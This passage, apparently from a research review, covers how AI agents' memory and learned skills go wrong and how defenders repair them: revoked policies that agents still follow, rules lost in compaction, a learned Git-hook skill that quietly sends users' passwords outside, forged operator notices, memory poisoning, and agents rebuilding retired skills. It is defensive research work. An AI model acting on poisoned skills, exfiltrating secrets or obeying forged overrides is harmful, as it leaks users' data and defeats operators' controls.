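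Results varied even more by scenario than by model. Agents took the unsafe action in 81% of trials when the system prompt had no relevant rule, and in 12.9% when it explicitly prohibited the action. Most of the unsafe actions in the second group came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The two groups used different scenarios, so the gap does not measure how much a prohibition helps.

The 43% figure also applies only to the direct tests. With plain text and no defense, agents took the unsafe action in about 5% of trials on cognee, 10% on Graphiti and 45% on Zep. The lower rates may be because the text included an explanation that one policy had replaced the other, and some of that explanation remained in the stored entries.

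Having a second agent review the decision did not help when it relied on the same memory store. In a further test on Graphiti, the reviewing agent ran its own query about what the policy required. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96% of runs. Filtering every agent's searches removed the problem.

The researchers also gave agents decoy tools to see whether they would act on a bad choice. Agents used the dangerous tool in 17% of runs without a defense and in 2% when revoked entries were filtered out. A guardrail that blocked dangerous commands left the rate at 17%, because the old policy also permitted actions that the guardrail did not classify as dangerous.

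### A guard that checks every search

An application can't filter entries by status if the store hides their status. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that sits between the agent and the store. It first removes entries marked as revoked by the store from each set of results, then withholds the older entry in any conflicting pair, leaving the store unchanged.

The guard treats two texts x and y as being about the same subject if they share enough of their important words:

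|W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|) ≥ 0.45

W(x) is the set of important words in x. The texts conflict if they also contain opposite terms, have no quantities in common, or differ in how many negations they use. For example, "Operators may transfer up to $1,000,000" and "Operators may transfer up to $10,000" share a subject but not an amount. If the dates show which text is older, the guard withholds the older text. Otherwise, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version guessed which text was older from the order of the search results. On one store, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

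Where the store showed its marks, the guard caught every revoked entry and no agent took an unsafe action in 1,620 trials. It was reading the same marks as an ordinary filter, so this shows little about its ability to detect conflicts. The plain-text tests are more informative:

| System | Unsafe actions without the guard | Unsafe actions with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| mem0, default setting | 5 of 810 | 0 of 810 |
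| mem0, expired entries included | 24 of 810 | 0 of 810 |
| Zep | 364 of 810 | 315 of 810 |
| cognee | 44 of 810 | 53 of 810 |
| Graphiti | 81 of 810 | 83 of 810 |

The mem0 figures without the guard are from trials that used the ordinary filter. The guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked records on Zep, because Zep splits one policy into several records and may revoke only some of them. Across all the plain-text tests, it also withheld 22 of 132 current facts. Two valid policies can look like a conflict. If transfers have one limit on weekdays and another on weekends, for example, the guard could hide the older policy.

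Revocation also has to happen before an agent acts on the entry and records its decision. In another test on Graphiti, the researchers saved an agent's unsafe decision as a new, current entry. Later agents then took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs, because the filter removed the revoked policy but not the new entry. When Graphiti processed the decision in its usual way, it discarded most of these entries, and the rate was 8% to 13%. An operator who revokes an entry should therefore also look for anything agents wrote while following it.

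### What short lifetimes cost

Making every entry expire within days could reduce the danger from old entries, but the agent would also forget useful things and have to learn them again. Each relearned lesson would be another entry for the gate to check. Even a 28-day limit would delete the notes from a company's annual audit long before the next one.

Old entries can also protect an agent. In Sunil and colleagues' tests, a few genuine records made a planted one much less likely to succeed. They hypothesized that a poisoned store would recover on its own as the planted entries lost trust with age. But genuine entries lose trust at the same rate, and an attacker can plant a new entry after the old records have gone.

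Revocation avoids some of these problems because it removes only what has become wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes research in which memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while stores that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends fast decay for customer service, where preferences change quickly, and slow decay for law and medicine. Lifetimes can also vary within one store. The periods below are starting points to adjust, not measured optima:

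| Entry | Lifetime | What renews it | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of an unfinished task | A few days | Nothing | The software deletes it |
| Fact about code or data | One month | A check against the current source | It stops loading |
| Lesson from the agent's own work | One month | New tests and a reviewer's approval | It returns to quarantine |
| User preference | Three months | The user | The software asks the user |
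| Safety rule | No automatic expiry | Its owner | The owner decides, and the rule applies until then |

### Keeping safety rules out of the expiry system

Safety rules need different treatment because an essential rule may rarely come up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against running a user's code outside a sandbox, an isolated environment. Most tasks don't involve that rule, so a system that keeps whatever helps with tasks will gradually drop it. Expiry dates that renew on use have the same effect. Later agents then can't tell that the rule ever existed, unless someone finds it in an old version of the store.

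Lin and colleagues also describe "safety memory dilution", in which an attacker adds many entries that closely resemble a safety rule. When the software removes duplicates, it may merge or delete the original rule. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined direct attacks of this kind. Their main evidence is a study by Shao and colleagues, which found that agents became less safe as their memory grew but did not measure whether the software deleted safety rules.

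Summaries produced by compaction provide stronger evidence. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it remained in the context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. Chen examined five of the models more closely and found violations in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped the rule and in none where the summary had kept it.

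Violations rose most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general norms such as not deleting a production database. Models often refuse to break general norms because of their training, but a company's own rules exist only as text. Chen kept the summaries short, and violations were rarer when longer ones were allowed. The experiment tested summaries within a session rather than expiry in a long-term store, but the agent loses the rule either way.

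An operator who monitors only task performance may not notice that compaction has removed rules from an agent's memory. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and about two in three after the tenth, while task scores barely changed. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build.

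The remedy is to store rules separately and exempt them from summarizing, fading and automatic deletion. Chen tested a version called constraint pinning, in which the software puts each rule back into the context word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to zero on all seven models, and pinning added about 47 tokens. In a separate test on three models, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions.

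The agent should have read-only access to this protected store. Otherwise an attacker's instructions, or a lesson like the refund rule, could end up permanently in every session. If software extracts the rules automatically, Shah and Kathrotia recommend taking them from trusted user messages before any untrusted content enters the context.

Pinning can fail when a message appears to change the rule. When Chen added a forged operator notice, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labeling the pinned rule as one that no message could override lowered the rate only to 10%. Real rule changes therefore need to reach the software through a channel that text in the conversation cannot imitate, such as an administrator's settings page.

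Rules become outdated too, and most of the revoked entries in Shen and colleagues' tests were company policies. A protected store that kept every version in force would recreate the problem they found. When the owner replaces a rule, the software should immediately stop loading the old version and keep it only in the history. Each rule should also have a review date, when the software reminds the owner to check the rule but leaves it in force.

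A model may fail to follow a written rule even when the rule is current and well protected. Shah and Kathrotia cite an analysis of agents' instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software. If a rule can be written as a permission, such as a list of allowed email domains, the software should enforce it directly so that the limit holds even if the text is lost.

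## Checking, repairing and retiring learned skills

A saved note usually makes one claim, so a reviewer can accept or reject it whole. A learned skill is a procedure with several steps, and it can include an unsafe step among useful ones. Rejecting the skill loses the useful steps, but accepting it lets the unsafe step into every task that uses the skill. *Learning by Doing* (2026) explains, in describing Zep's skill system, that an agent follows a skill as instructions. A bad skill can therefore also do more damage than a bad note.

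In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow one such skill from beginning to end. A user asks Claude Code for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically on events such as switching branches. The hook should send local configuration files, which often contain passwords and access keys, to an address described as the team's. The user also asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. AutoSkill, a program that turns an agent's past tasks into skills, writes the procedure into the skill library.

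In a later session, a user asks for the standard Git hooks for a fresh copy of a project. The agent loads the skill and writes a hook that sends the user's configuration files to the outside address. Without the skill, it handles the same request with a script that copies templates locally and sends nothing. The user gets working hooks either way, so a test of whether the agent finished the task would not reveal the difference.

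Mao and colleagues call this "skill misevolution". It causes harm only if the agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieves that skill for a later task, and follows it. They call these steps "gates", and a defender can intervene at any of them.

### Keeping only the skill library

Mao and colleagues built a test environment called SkillMisevo-Gym to observe each gate separately. Every task starts in a new container with a new conversation, and only the skill library carries over from earlier tasks, so a lasting change in behavior must come from the library.

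The accompanying benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. In each episode, the agent alternates between batches of three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones until it has done nine of each, updating its library after each batch. A fresh agent then receives the final library and three more harmless tasks. Any harm it causes is a sign of inherited behavior.

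The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. They paired each agent with each of five methods for learning skills, and also tested Hermes with its built-in method, making 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. The evidence is weak for one of the 15, OpenClaw with the SkillClaw method. It caused harm in one of 75 tasks, the same number as with no learned skills, and a second judging model found no harm in either case.

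Learning skills raised the completion rate on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but raised harm on malicious tasks in 17. The EvoSkill method led to harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks on every agent, while SkillOpt led to none. With AutoSkill, the rate ranged from 15% on OpenClaw to 29% on Codex. An operator who moves to a different agent should therefore test again, even if the model and learning method stay the same.

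In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while task completion barely changed. Most of the harm therefore came from what the agents had learned on the malicious tasks. These rates aren't a measure of how common the problem is in practice, because half the learning tasks were malicious and the researchers had searched for situations in which skill learning goes wrong. In some of these situations, a harmless label such as "monitoring" became attached to a harmful procedure. In others, a template lost its limits on what data to collect, or a skill kept the full sequence of collecting and sending data when later tasks needed only the local part.

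In a further test of two combinations, average harm in the new session rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after just three malicious tasks and reached 41.3% after nine. The increase was large in both combinations, but the exact rates are doubtful because Claude Code with AutoSkill reached 34.7% here and only 16.0% in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates had little effect on harm. Agents caused harm in 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks when the malicious tasks came early in the episode, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came late, because more tasks followed an early unsafe update. A defender should therefore check a skill before an agent first reuses it rather than wait for a periodic audit.

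### What a reviewer would see

Another model, Kimi K2, rated how legitimate the unsafe step in each skill would look to a reviewer, from 1 (blatant) to 5 (fully disguised as ordinary practice, such as a backup). A step that scores 4 looks legitimate except to a reviewer who focuses on security. The Git-hook skill scored 4 for stealth, even though it scored the maximum of 5 for unsafe content. AutoSkill's unsafe skills averaged between 3.99 and 4.15 for stealth on the four agents.

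A developer who checks only whether such a skill works might well approve it, particularly when agents write faster than people can review. Reviewers need to ask specific questions, such as where each step sends data or what permission it assumes.

No human checked the stealth ratings, but three annotators labeled about 100 skills for unsafe content, and Kimi agreed with the majority on 91% of them. It missed five of the 40 skills that the annotators considered unsafe. A model that looks specifically for unsafe content can therefore find most of these skills, including many that a hurried reader might miss.

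### How SafeEvolve repairs a skill

Mao and colleagues' defense, SafeEvolve, works with existing learning methods and acts both when an agent saves a skill and when it later uses one:

1. The learning method proposes a new or revised skill.
2. A model called the critic reads the proposal along with its lineage, a record of the skill's origin, revisions, audits and past results. It gives the skill a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages.
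3. A model called the deleter removes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything, even a safeguard.
4. The critic scores the edited version, which replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. SafeEvolve makes up to two attempts.
5. When a task needs a skill, the software ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk.
6. If the task causes harm, the software adds one to the harm count of every skill the agent retrieved for it.
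7. The software retires a skill after two harmful uses, or if its risk score reaches 0.6. It also retires a skill whose usefulness is below 0.35 after two observations.

For the Git-hook skill, the deleter should remove the lines that send files to the outside address and keep the steps that install and test the hook. Mao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent had to write a build pipeline that reported its own performance. With an ordinary AutoSkill library, the pipeline sent out the machine's environment settings, which can include passwords. With SafeEvolve, the pipeline called a shared reporting routine and sent nothing outside. Two of the four skills written in that SafeEvolve episode were still unsafe, but the agent didn't retrieve either in the new session.

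A skill's lineage record has to survive edits and merges, or an unsafe skill could lose its history when the agent combines it with another. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, recommends logging every operation that adds, refines, merges, splits or prunes a skill.

Some of SafeEvolve's rules are risky. If both repair attempts fail, SafeEvolve adds the original skill to the library unchanged, with the audit attached. It would retire the skill at a risk score of 0.6 or more, but a skill that scored 0.5 would remain available. An operator could instead quarantine every skill with a failed repair. The harm count also rises for every skill the agent retrieved, including harmless ones, and only if the harm is detected. The benchmark's judge was given the harmful goal to look for, whereas in a real company a hook that quietly sends out passwords may look like a success.

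Deletion can't repair a skill that lacks a necessary limit. If a procedure is safe on test data but dangerous on customer records, and its text mentions neither, there is nothing useful to delete. *SkillHarness* (2026) addresses this by attaching conditions to each skill, including "risk guards" that the environment must satisfy before the agent can use the skill.

Editing a skill can also remove a safeguard by mistake, and an ordinary performance test may not show the loss. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) examines this problem in agents that control household devices and other equipment. Developers often shorten a skill after upgrading the model because benchmark scores stay the same without the deleted text. But if every test of a camera skill involves someone who is allowed to watch, deleting the line about who may watch won't change the scores. The paper therefore proposes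 allowing a deletion only if the agent still does its permitted tasks about as well as before and causes no unauthorized effects in tests designed to exercise the deleted text.

### What the repairs cost

SafeEvolve reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but task completion fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. During the learning phase, the average completion rate for harmless tasks had stayed within about 0.4 percentage points of the rate without a defense.

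The researchers also tested a variant, SafeEvolve-UP, designed to preserve more of each skill's usefulness. It accepts a repair only if the edited skill still performs well on a small set of harmless tasks. It also removes risky skills in stages, first lowering a skill's rank, then placing it in a quarantine the operator can reverse, and finally retiring it.

For comparison, they tested two existing defenses for OpenClaw. SecureClaw audits the agent's setup and tightens it according to fixed rules, while ClawKeeper uses safety skills, plugins and a separate program that watches the agent. A control called Utility-only managed the library by usefulness alone, without reading the skills or receiving any safety information. The results average AutoSkill and EvoSkill on OpenClaw and give percentages of new-session tasks:

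| Defense | Caused harm | Completed | Retrieved an unsafe skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 53.3 | 35.3 |
| Utility-only | 8.0 | 72.0 | 30.7 |
| SecureClaw | 4.7 | 60.0 | 24.7 |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3 | 59.3 | 25.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 | 8.7 |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 5.3 | 60.7 | 17.3 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3 | 52.0 | 11.3 |

Each row covers only 150 tasks. Harm occurred in six tasks under SafeEvolve, seven under SecureClaw and eight under SafeEvolve-UP, and these differences are too small to rank the three defenses on harm. Completion differed more, with 90 tasks completed under SecureClaw, 78 under SafeEvolve-UP and 61 under SafeEvolve.

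SafeEvolve and its variant were better at keeping unsafe skills out of use. With SecureClaw, the agent still retrieved an unsafe skill in about a quarter of the tasks, though it rarely caused harm. SecureClaw is made for OpenClaw, so a different agent that inherits the library might load the same skills without that protection. An operator could use SecureClaw to limit harm and SafeEvolve to clean the library, but Mao and colleagues didn't test them together.

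The averages also hide a large difference between the two learning methods. The number of harmful tasks out of 75 was:

| Defense | AutoSkill | EvoSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 21 |
| Utility-only | 12 | 0 |
| SecureClaw | 7 | 0 |
| ClawKeeper | 11 | 0 |
| SafeEvolve | 5 | 1 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 6 | 2 |

With EvoSkill, managing the library by usefulness alone (Utility-only) eliminated the harm, so SafeEvolve's safety checks had nothing left to improve. With AutoSkill, neither Utility-only nor ClawKeeper helped, and SafeEvolve had the lowest count. An operator should therefore test a defense with the learning method the agent uses.

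SafeEvolve also did little to stop agents from carrying out malicious requests in the first place. Harm on the malicious learning tasks fell only from 70.4% to 66.0%.

### When the evidence justifies retirement

The paper's appendix shows that retirement kept harmful skills out of use. With SafeEvolve, 121 AutoSkill skills and 48 EvoSkill skills reached the limit of two harmful uses, and agents retrieved none of them again. With retirement switched off, agents again retrieved 100 of 106 such skills with AutoSkill and all 44 with EvoSkill. Agents rarely abandon a harmful skill by themselves, perhaps because it still helps them finish tasks.

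The benefit to users was much smaller. Retirement reduced harmful new-session tasks from eight to six, while completed tasks fell from 91 to 61. All of the improvement came from AutoSkill, where harmful tasks fell from eight to five, while with EvoSkill they rose from none to one.

Some of the drop in task completion may come from retiring good skills on too little evidence. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether selection methods can identify good skills, using 100 skills and 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Given one run with each skill, the methods chose the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Two methods that were given two runs per skill chose correctly 48.6% of the time.

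SafeEvolve's usefulness rule can also take effect after two observations. Suppose, for illustration, that usefulness is the share of tasks an agent completes with a skill. A skill that succeeds 60% of the time would fail its first two tasks with probability 0.4² = 0.16 and fall below the threshold. A skill that succeeds 30% of the time would complete at least one of the two, and so be kept, with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If the software waited for ten tasks, it would wrongly retire the better skill about 5% of the time and keep the worse one about 35% of the time.

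*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more patient rule. It protects a new skill until there is enough evidence to judge it, and removes it permanently only if

u + z · SE(u) < 0

where u is the skill's estimated utility, SE(u) is the uncertainty in that estimate, and z sets the required level of confidence. In other words, even an optimistic estimate must show that the skill makes performance worse. A skill that the agent has merely outgrown can return later if the agent starts failing without it.

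This rule would suit a skill that seems useless, but not one that seems unsafe. The Git-hook skill helps agents finish their tasks, so its estimated utility could stay positive however many passwords it leaked. An operator therefore needs a separate rule for safety. Judging usefulness slowly avoids discarding good skills by chance, but a single confirmed leak is reason enough to quarantine a skill until someone has examined it.

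Age is not a good substitute for either kind of evidence. Hermes has a maintenance program that marks skills as stale after 30 days and archives them after 90, which the operator can reverse. Mao and colleagues did not run it because their episodes were too short, but in their tests an unsafe skill could cause harm within a few tasks of being written.

A skill that fails in some situations can be repaired instead of retired. *Skill-V* (2026) describes a library that keeps testing its skills against new experience and corrects a skill's boundaries when the evidence shows they are wrong. This could preserve a useful procedure that causes trouble only outside its original setting.

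### Whether filtering leaves stealthier skills behind

A filter removes the unsafe skills it recognizes, so any that remain might be the ones that are hardest for it to detect. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about training AI models, though not about skill libraries, by analogy with predation, which favors well-camouflaged prey. Such selection can favor concealment even if nothing intends to deceive.

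Mao and colleagues' results don't show this. The average stealth score of unsafe skills fell from 3.94 without a defense to 3.49 with SafeEvolve. The unsafe steps did apply more widely beyond the original task, and their generality score rose from 3.08 to 3.36 on a five-point scale. The entire increase came from AutoSkill, while the score for EvoSkill fell slightly.

Both changes are hard to attribute to the critic. Under Utility-only, which never reads a skill's text, the stealth score fell further, to 3.38. The averages also include every unsafe skill that the agents wrote, not just those that survived the filter. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of selection for concealment, but it was not designed to rule that out.

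Six updates may also be too few for selection to have much effect. SafeEvolve's learning method uses completed tasks and the existing library but not the critic's verdicts, so it has little opportunity to learn what passes the critic's check. Over more updates, unsafe skills that the critic missed could still become the basis for new ones. The risk would be greater if the learning method were rewarded for passing the check. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies a related case, where competitive pressure encourages deceptive strategies as agents evolve.

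How selective a filter is depends partly on how much evidence it uses. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) studied a system that tests each proposed change to an agent before accepting it. With three trial games per decision, the system accepted 4 of 9 changes that broke a tool file and 36 of 87 that left it intact, which are similar rates. With ten games, it accepted none of the 12 changes that broke the file and 29 of the 74 others. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, the ten-game result could still be due to chance.

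Lin and colleagues argue that when agents compete and only the best performers survive, safer variants could disappear because their safety checks slow them down. Testing each surviving agent separately would not reveal what the competition had eliminated. They did not measure this effect, but the possibility gives operators a reason to record the skills they remove as well as those they keep. A person could then compare a sample of both, without knowing which skills were kept, and judge whether the unsafe skills that survived were harder to recognize than the unsafe ones that were removed.

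### Skills with no unsafe step

Some skills make an agent less safe even though every step is harmless, so the critic would have nothing to delete. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave harmless skills to five models and tested them on three benchmarks. The skills raised accuracy on ordinary tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average, but when a user made a harmful request, they also raised the share of runs with an unsafe action by 10.3 points. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a cellphone, but with skills it did so despite recognizing the danger.

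Unlike in the Git-hook example, where the later request was innocent and the harm came from the skill, the request here is harmful and the skill makes the agent better able, or more willing, to carry it out. Zhao and colleagues found much the same effect with harmless memory entries.

Expert-written procedures had a similar effect, so the problem doesn't depend on how the agent learned the skill. Revising the skills over 100 rounds, using only harmless tasks, raised performance on those tasks by another 9.6 points but also raised unsafe actions by another 4.9 points. On one model, Qwen3-30B, removing the procedural steps from the skills reduced unsafe actions by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark, but those steps are the main reason to save a skill.

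Checking each action before it runs worked better. The checker saw the user's request, the history of the task and the proposed action, and could stop the run. The results for Qwen3-30B, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs, no skills | Unsafe runs, skills | Unsafe runs, skills and checker | Harmless tasks completed, no skills | Harmless tasks completed, skills | Harmless tasks completed, skills and checker |
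|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 71 | 87 | 44 | 62 | 70 | 68 |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 23 | 31 | 7 | 69 | 79 | 72 |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 54 | 66 | 20 | 51 | 60 | 52 |

With the checker, the agent was safer than it had been without skills and completed slightly more of the harmless tasks. But it still took an unsafe action in 44% of the household runs, so the skills themselves also need checking.

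A harm count could be misleading for skills like these. If two harmful requests lead the agent to retrieve a good file-upload skill, SafeEvolve would retire the skill even though the fault lies in the requests. Before retiring a skill, a reviewer should check whether it also causes harm on innocent requests.

The best way to find out how a skill changes an agent's behavior is to run the same tasks with and without it. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) uses this method to find effects that are hard to predict from the skill's text. One skill ended with an instruction to commit and document the work. The agent treated this as the end of the task, whereas without the skill it went on to validate its work. Each comparison used only one run with the skill and one without, so a tester should repeat the runs before drawing a conclusion.

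### Making sure the old version stops running

Agents may keep using the old version of a skill after it has been repaired or retired in the library. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps a saved reference to a skill's code. In one case, OpenClaw's developers had fixed a packaging skill so that it no longer included private version-control files. The library listed the fixed version and the software selected it, but the saved reference still ran the old code, so the package contained the private files as well as the correct document.

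The researchers compared three ways of finding a skill's code after an update, with 12 runs for each. All 12 runs that reused the saved reference executed the old code. The other 24 runs, which either looked up the current version or rechecked the reference before each use, avoided this problem.

To detect such mismatches, the software should record a hash of the code that runs, not just the version it selected. In a separate test, two small Qwen models diagnosed faulty skills and chose repairs. With ordinary logs, the next task succeeded without harm in 76 of 154 cases. Adding records of the executed code raised this to 101. A simple rule that compared hashes and saved references reached 100 without a model for diagnosis. Restoring every approved skill and restarting the system reached 107 but took longer.

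An agent could also change a skill after someone has approved it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes keeping a skill fixed for the whole session once an agent has loaded it. If an operator approves an edit, the edited skill counts as new and needs verification before the next session. But an agent that has already loaded an unsafe skill may keep following it after the operator retires it, so the operator should also end any session in which the skill is loaded.

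Zep's system links each skill to the records that support it. When a person deletes one of those records, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable. This would help once someone had traced the Git-hook skill to the original request, and it matters more because Zep can admit skills without human review. Deleting the record would not disable a skill that failed to cite it, and an agent could still rebuild a retired skill from other text it had left behind.

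## Purging an entry and everything derived from it

Deleting a bad entry removes one record. By then, the agent may have summarized the entry, built a skill on it, or acted on it and saved the outcome. A purge has to reach these derived artifacts too. The order of the steps matters, because a running agent can write bad material back while an operator is deleting it:

1. Stop writes. Pause every session, background job and synchronization process that can change the store, and end any session that has already loaded the entry.
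2. Copy the evidence. Save the store, its version history and the relevant transcripts offline, where no agent can read them.
3. Find the first point of entry. Work back from the bad entry to the moment its content first reached an agent.
4. Trace what came from it. List the summaries, skills, search records, caches and later decisions that depend on the entry, and any backup that could restore it.
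5. Choose a remedy. Delete selectively, roll the store back to a clean version, or wipe it.
6. Test. Check that the behavior has gone and that unrelated memories still work, then let writes resume.

The first point of entry is often earlier than the bad entry. The refund rule in Shao and colleagues' simulation, for example, grew out of a single refund. If an operator deleted only the rule, the agent could read the record of that refund and write the rule again. When the starting point is uncertain, the operator should choose the earliest plausible one. This may create extra work, but choosing a later one could leave bad material in a version that everyone believes is clean.

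The pause has to cover every copy of the store. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to remove information from models and agents, warns that an agent can keep using a cached copy after an operator deletes the source. A disconnected copy can also restore the entry when it reconnects, so a laptop that was offline during the purge should load the cleaned store before it can upload anything.

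### Keeping evidence of something that should be gone

Investigators need much of what a purge destroys: the entry's exact wording, its source, the sessions that loaded it and the actions that followed. Without these, they can't tell whether the same source supplied other entries or which users the bad one affected. Operators have to copy this information before deleting the entry because some products, such as Google's Memory Bank, soon discard the history of deleted entries.

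But a copy kept as evidence still contains the purged material. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that even the history an operator uses to trace an entry can preserve it. How much this matters depends on the reason for the purge. If the aim is to stop a behavior, a copy does no harm as long as no agent can load it. If the entry contains a leaked password or a patient's diagnosis, every readable copy prolongs the exposure, and the patient may have a legal right to have the data erased.

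A workable compromise is to encrypt the copy, give access only to named investigators and set a date for destroying it. After that date, the operator keeps a log with the entry's identifier, source and dates, but not its text. A hash of the text would help someone recognize the entry if it came back, but it isn't safe for short, predictable values such as phone numbers, because anyone could hash every possible number and find the match. A hash that depends on a secret key avoids this if the operator stores the key separately.

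### Where a revoked skill survives

An agent can rebuild a skill that an operator has removed from its library, using pieces left in transcripts, archives or notes. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, present a benchmark for this problem and a defense against it. The defense searches six places for traces of the revoked skill:

- the registry of skills the agent can call
- vector memory
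- files
- transcripts
- tool descriptions
- a behavior gate, which the benchmark represents only with a placeholder

The software prepares a deletion in each place before carrying out any of them, and cancels them all if any preparation fails. This makes a half-finished purge less likely. The deletions are reversible, so an operator who needs permanent erasure has to complete it separately.

The search can miss something, so another component tracks material that comes from a known trace. The agent may read or summarize this material, but the software checks it again before the agent saves it as a lasting file, registers it as a tool or runs it.

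Without a defense, the agent rebuilt the revoked skill in all 88 attack cases. It did so in 66 cases with an earlier, simpler set of rules and in 10 with the full defense, under which it also completed all 64 ordinary tasks. The result without a defense doesn't measure how often agents rebuild skills in practice, because Shan and colleagues designed every case to contain usable traces. They also simulated the registry, the outside actions and code execution.

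The figure of 10 may be optimistic too. The simpler rules and the full defense both blocked 8.1% of the 160 test cases. They differed in "audit-only" decisions, where the software records a suspicious action but lets it continue. These rose from 5.6% to 45.6% of cases. The researchers caution that such decisions are not evidence of enforcement in a real product, so an operator would still have to decide which should become blocks.

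Blocking more would also stop more harmless work. The researchers tested agents on 128 harmless tasks that resembled rebuilding a skill, such as writing a helper script or summarizing an archive. Agents passed 84% of them without a defense, 74% with the full defense, and 19% with a more aggressive version that blocked 80% of the tasks.

### Summaries that several entries share

A bad entry often feeds into a summary that also draws on good ones. Deleting the summary loses useful information, while keeping it may preserve the bad entry's influence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, handle this with reference counting, which records how many sources support each derived item. Their software works as follows:

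1. It adds the bad entry to a blocklist, so searches skip it immediately.
2. It follows the recorded links from the entry to everything derived from it.
3. It lowers the count of each shared item and marks the agent's saved reflections as outdated.
4. It deletes any item whose count has reached zero.
5. It deletes the entry and its search vector, and rebuilds the whole index once the blocklist exceeds 100 entries.

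A log records each deletion, with every record linked by a hash to the one before, so later tampering would show.

Suppose a summary of customer-service lessons draws on four entries, one of which is the refund rule. When an operator deletes the rule, the summary's source count falls from four to three and the summary stays. Its text may still advise the agent that refunds earn high ratings, because the count tracks only how many sources remain. The operator should therefore rewrite the summary from the three surviving entries. The paper is inconsistent here, since its formal definition removes everything derived from a deleted entry but its procedure keeps shared items.

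Wang and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with 2,000 entries in memory. They measured how accurately the memory answered questions about deleted and retained entries, in percent:

| Question set | Deleted entries, before | Deleted entries, after | Retained entries, before | Retained entries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 78 | 14 | 54 | 56 |
| MedMCQA | 84 | 30 | 92 | 90 |
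| MedReason | 68 | 26 | 64 | 64 |

A separate test covered storing, querying, deleting and probing. Searches found the deleted entries every time before the purge and never afterwards, while the retained entries stayed available.

The researchers also compared their method with rebuilding the memory from only the entries worth keeping. Accuracy on the forgotten questions was about the same, 71% against 72%. But the full method also retrained the model's weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory procedure. Its figures also match those the paper reports elsewhere for 1,000 deletions, though the comparison is labeled as covering 100. When the researchers cleaned only the memory in a MedQA test, the whole agent still answered 86% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 89% originally. A medical model has probably learned many of the same facts in training.

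### How much survives a rewritten summary

Rewriting a summary reduces leakage but may not stop it. The survey by Xu and colleagues reports figures from an earlier study, *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), which planted canaries in chat histories. A canary is an invented string that appears nowhere else, so a model that repeats it must have found it in memory. The study tried several kinds of deletion, then probed the agent with direct and indirect questions and attempts to get around its refusals. The table gives the leakage score for whichever layer leaked more, the original text or the summaries. A score of 0 means no probe recovered a canary.

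| Deletion | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Original text deleted, summaries rewritten | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Original text and summaries both purged | 0 | 0 |
| Canary replaced with a redaction mark everywhere | 0 | 0 |

About half the leakage remained after the software rewrote the summaries, so an operator should test a rewritten summary before trusting it. Neither model is recent, and the deletion tests may have used only part of the study's sample, since the survey reports 50 histories and the study describes 500.

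Canaries are also unusually easy to remove because the tester knows the exact string and can search for it everywhere. A habit or preference has no fixed wording, so an agent can restate it in a summary that shares no distinctive words with the original.

### The standard of an agent that never saw the entry

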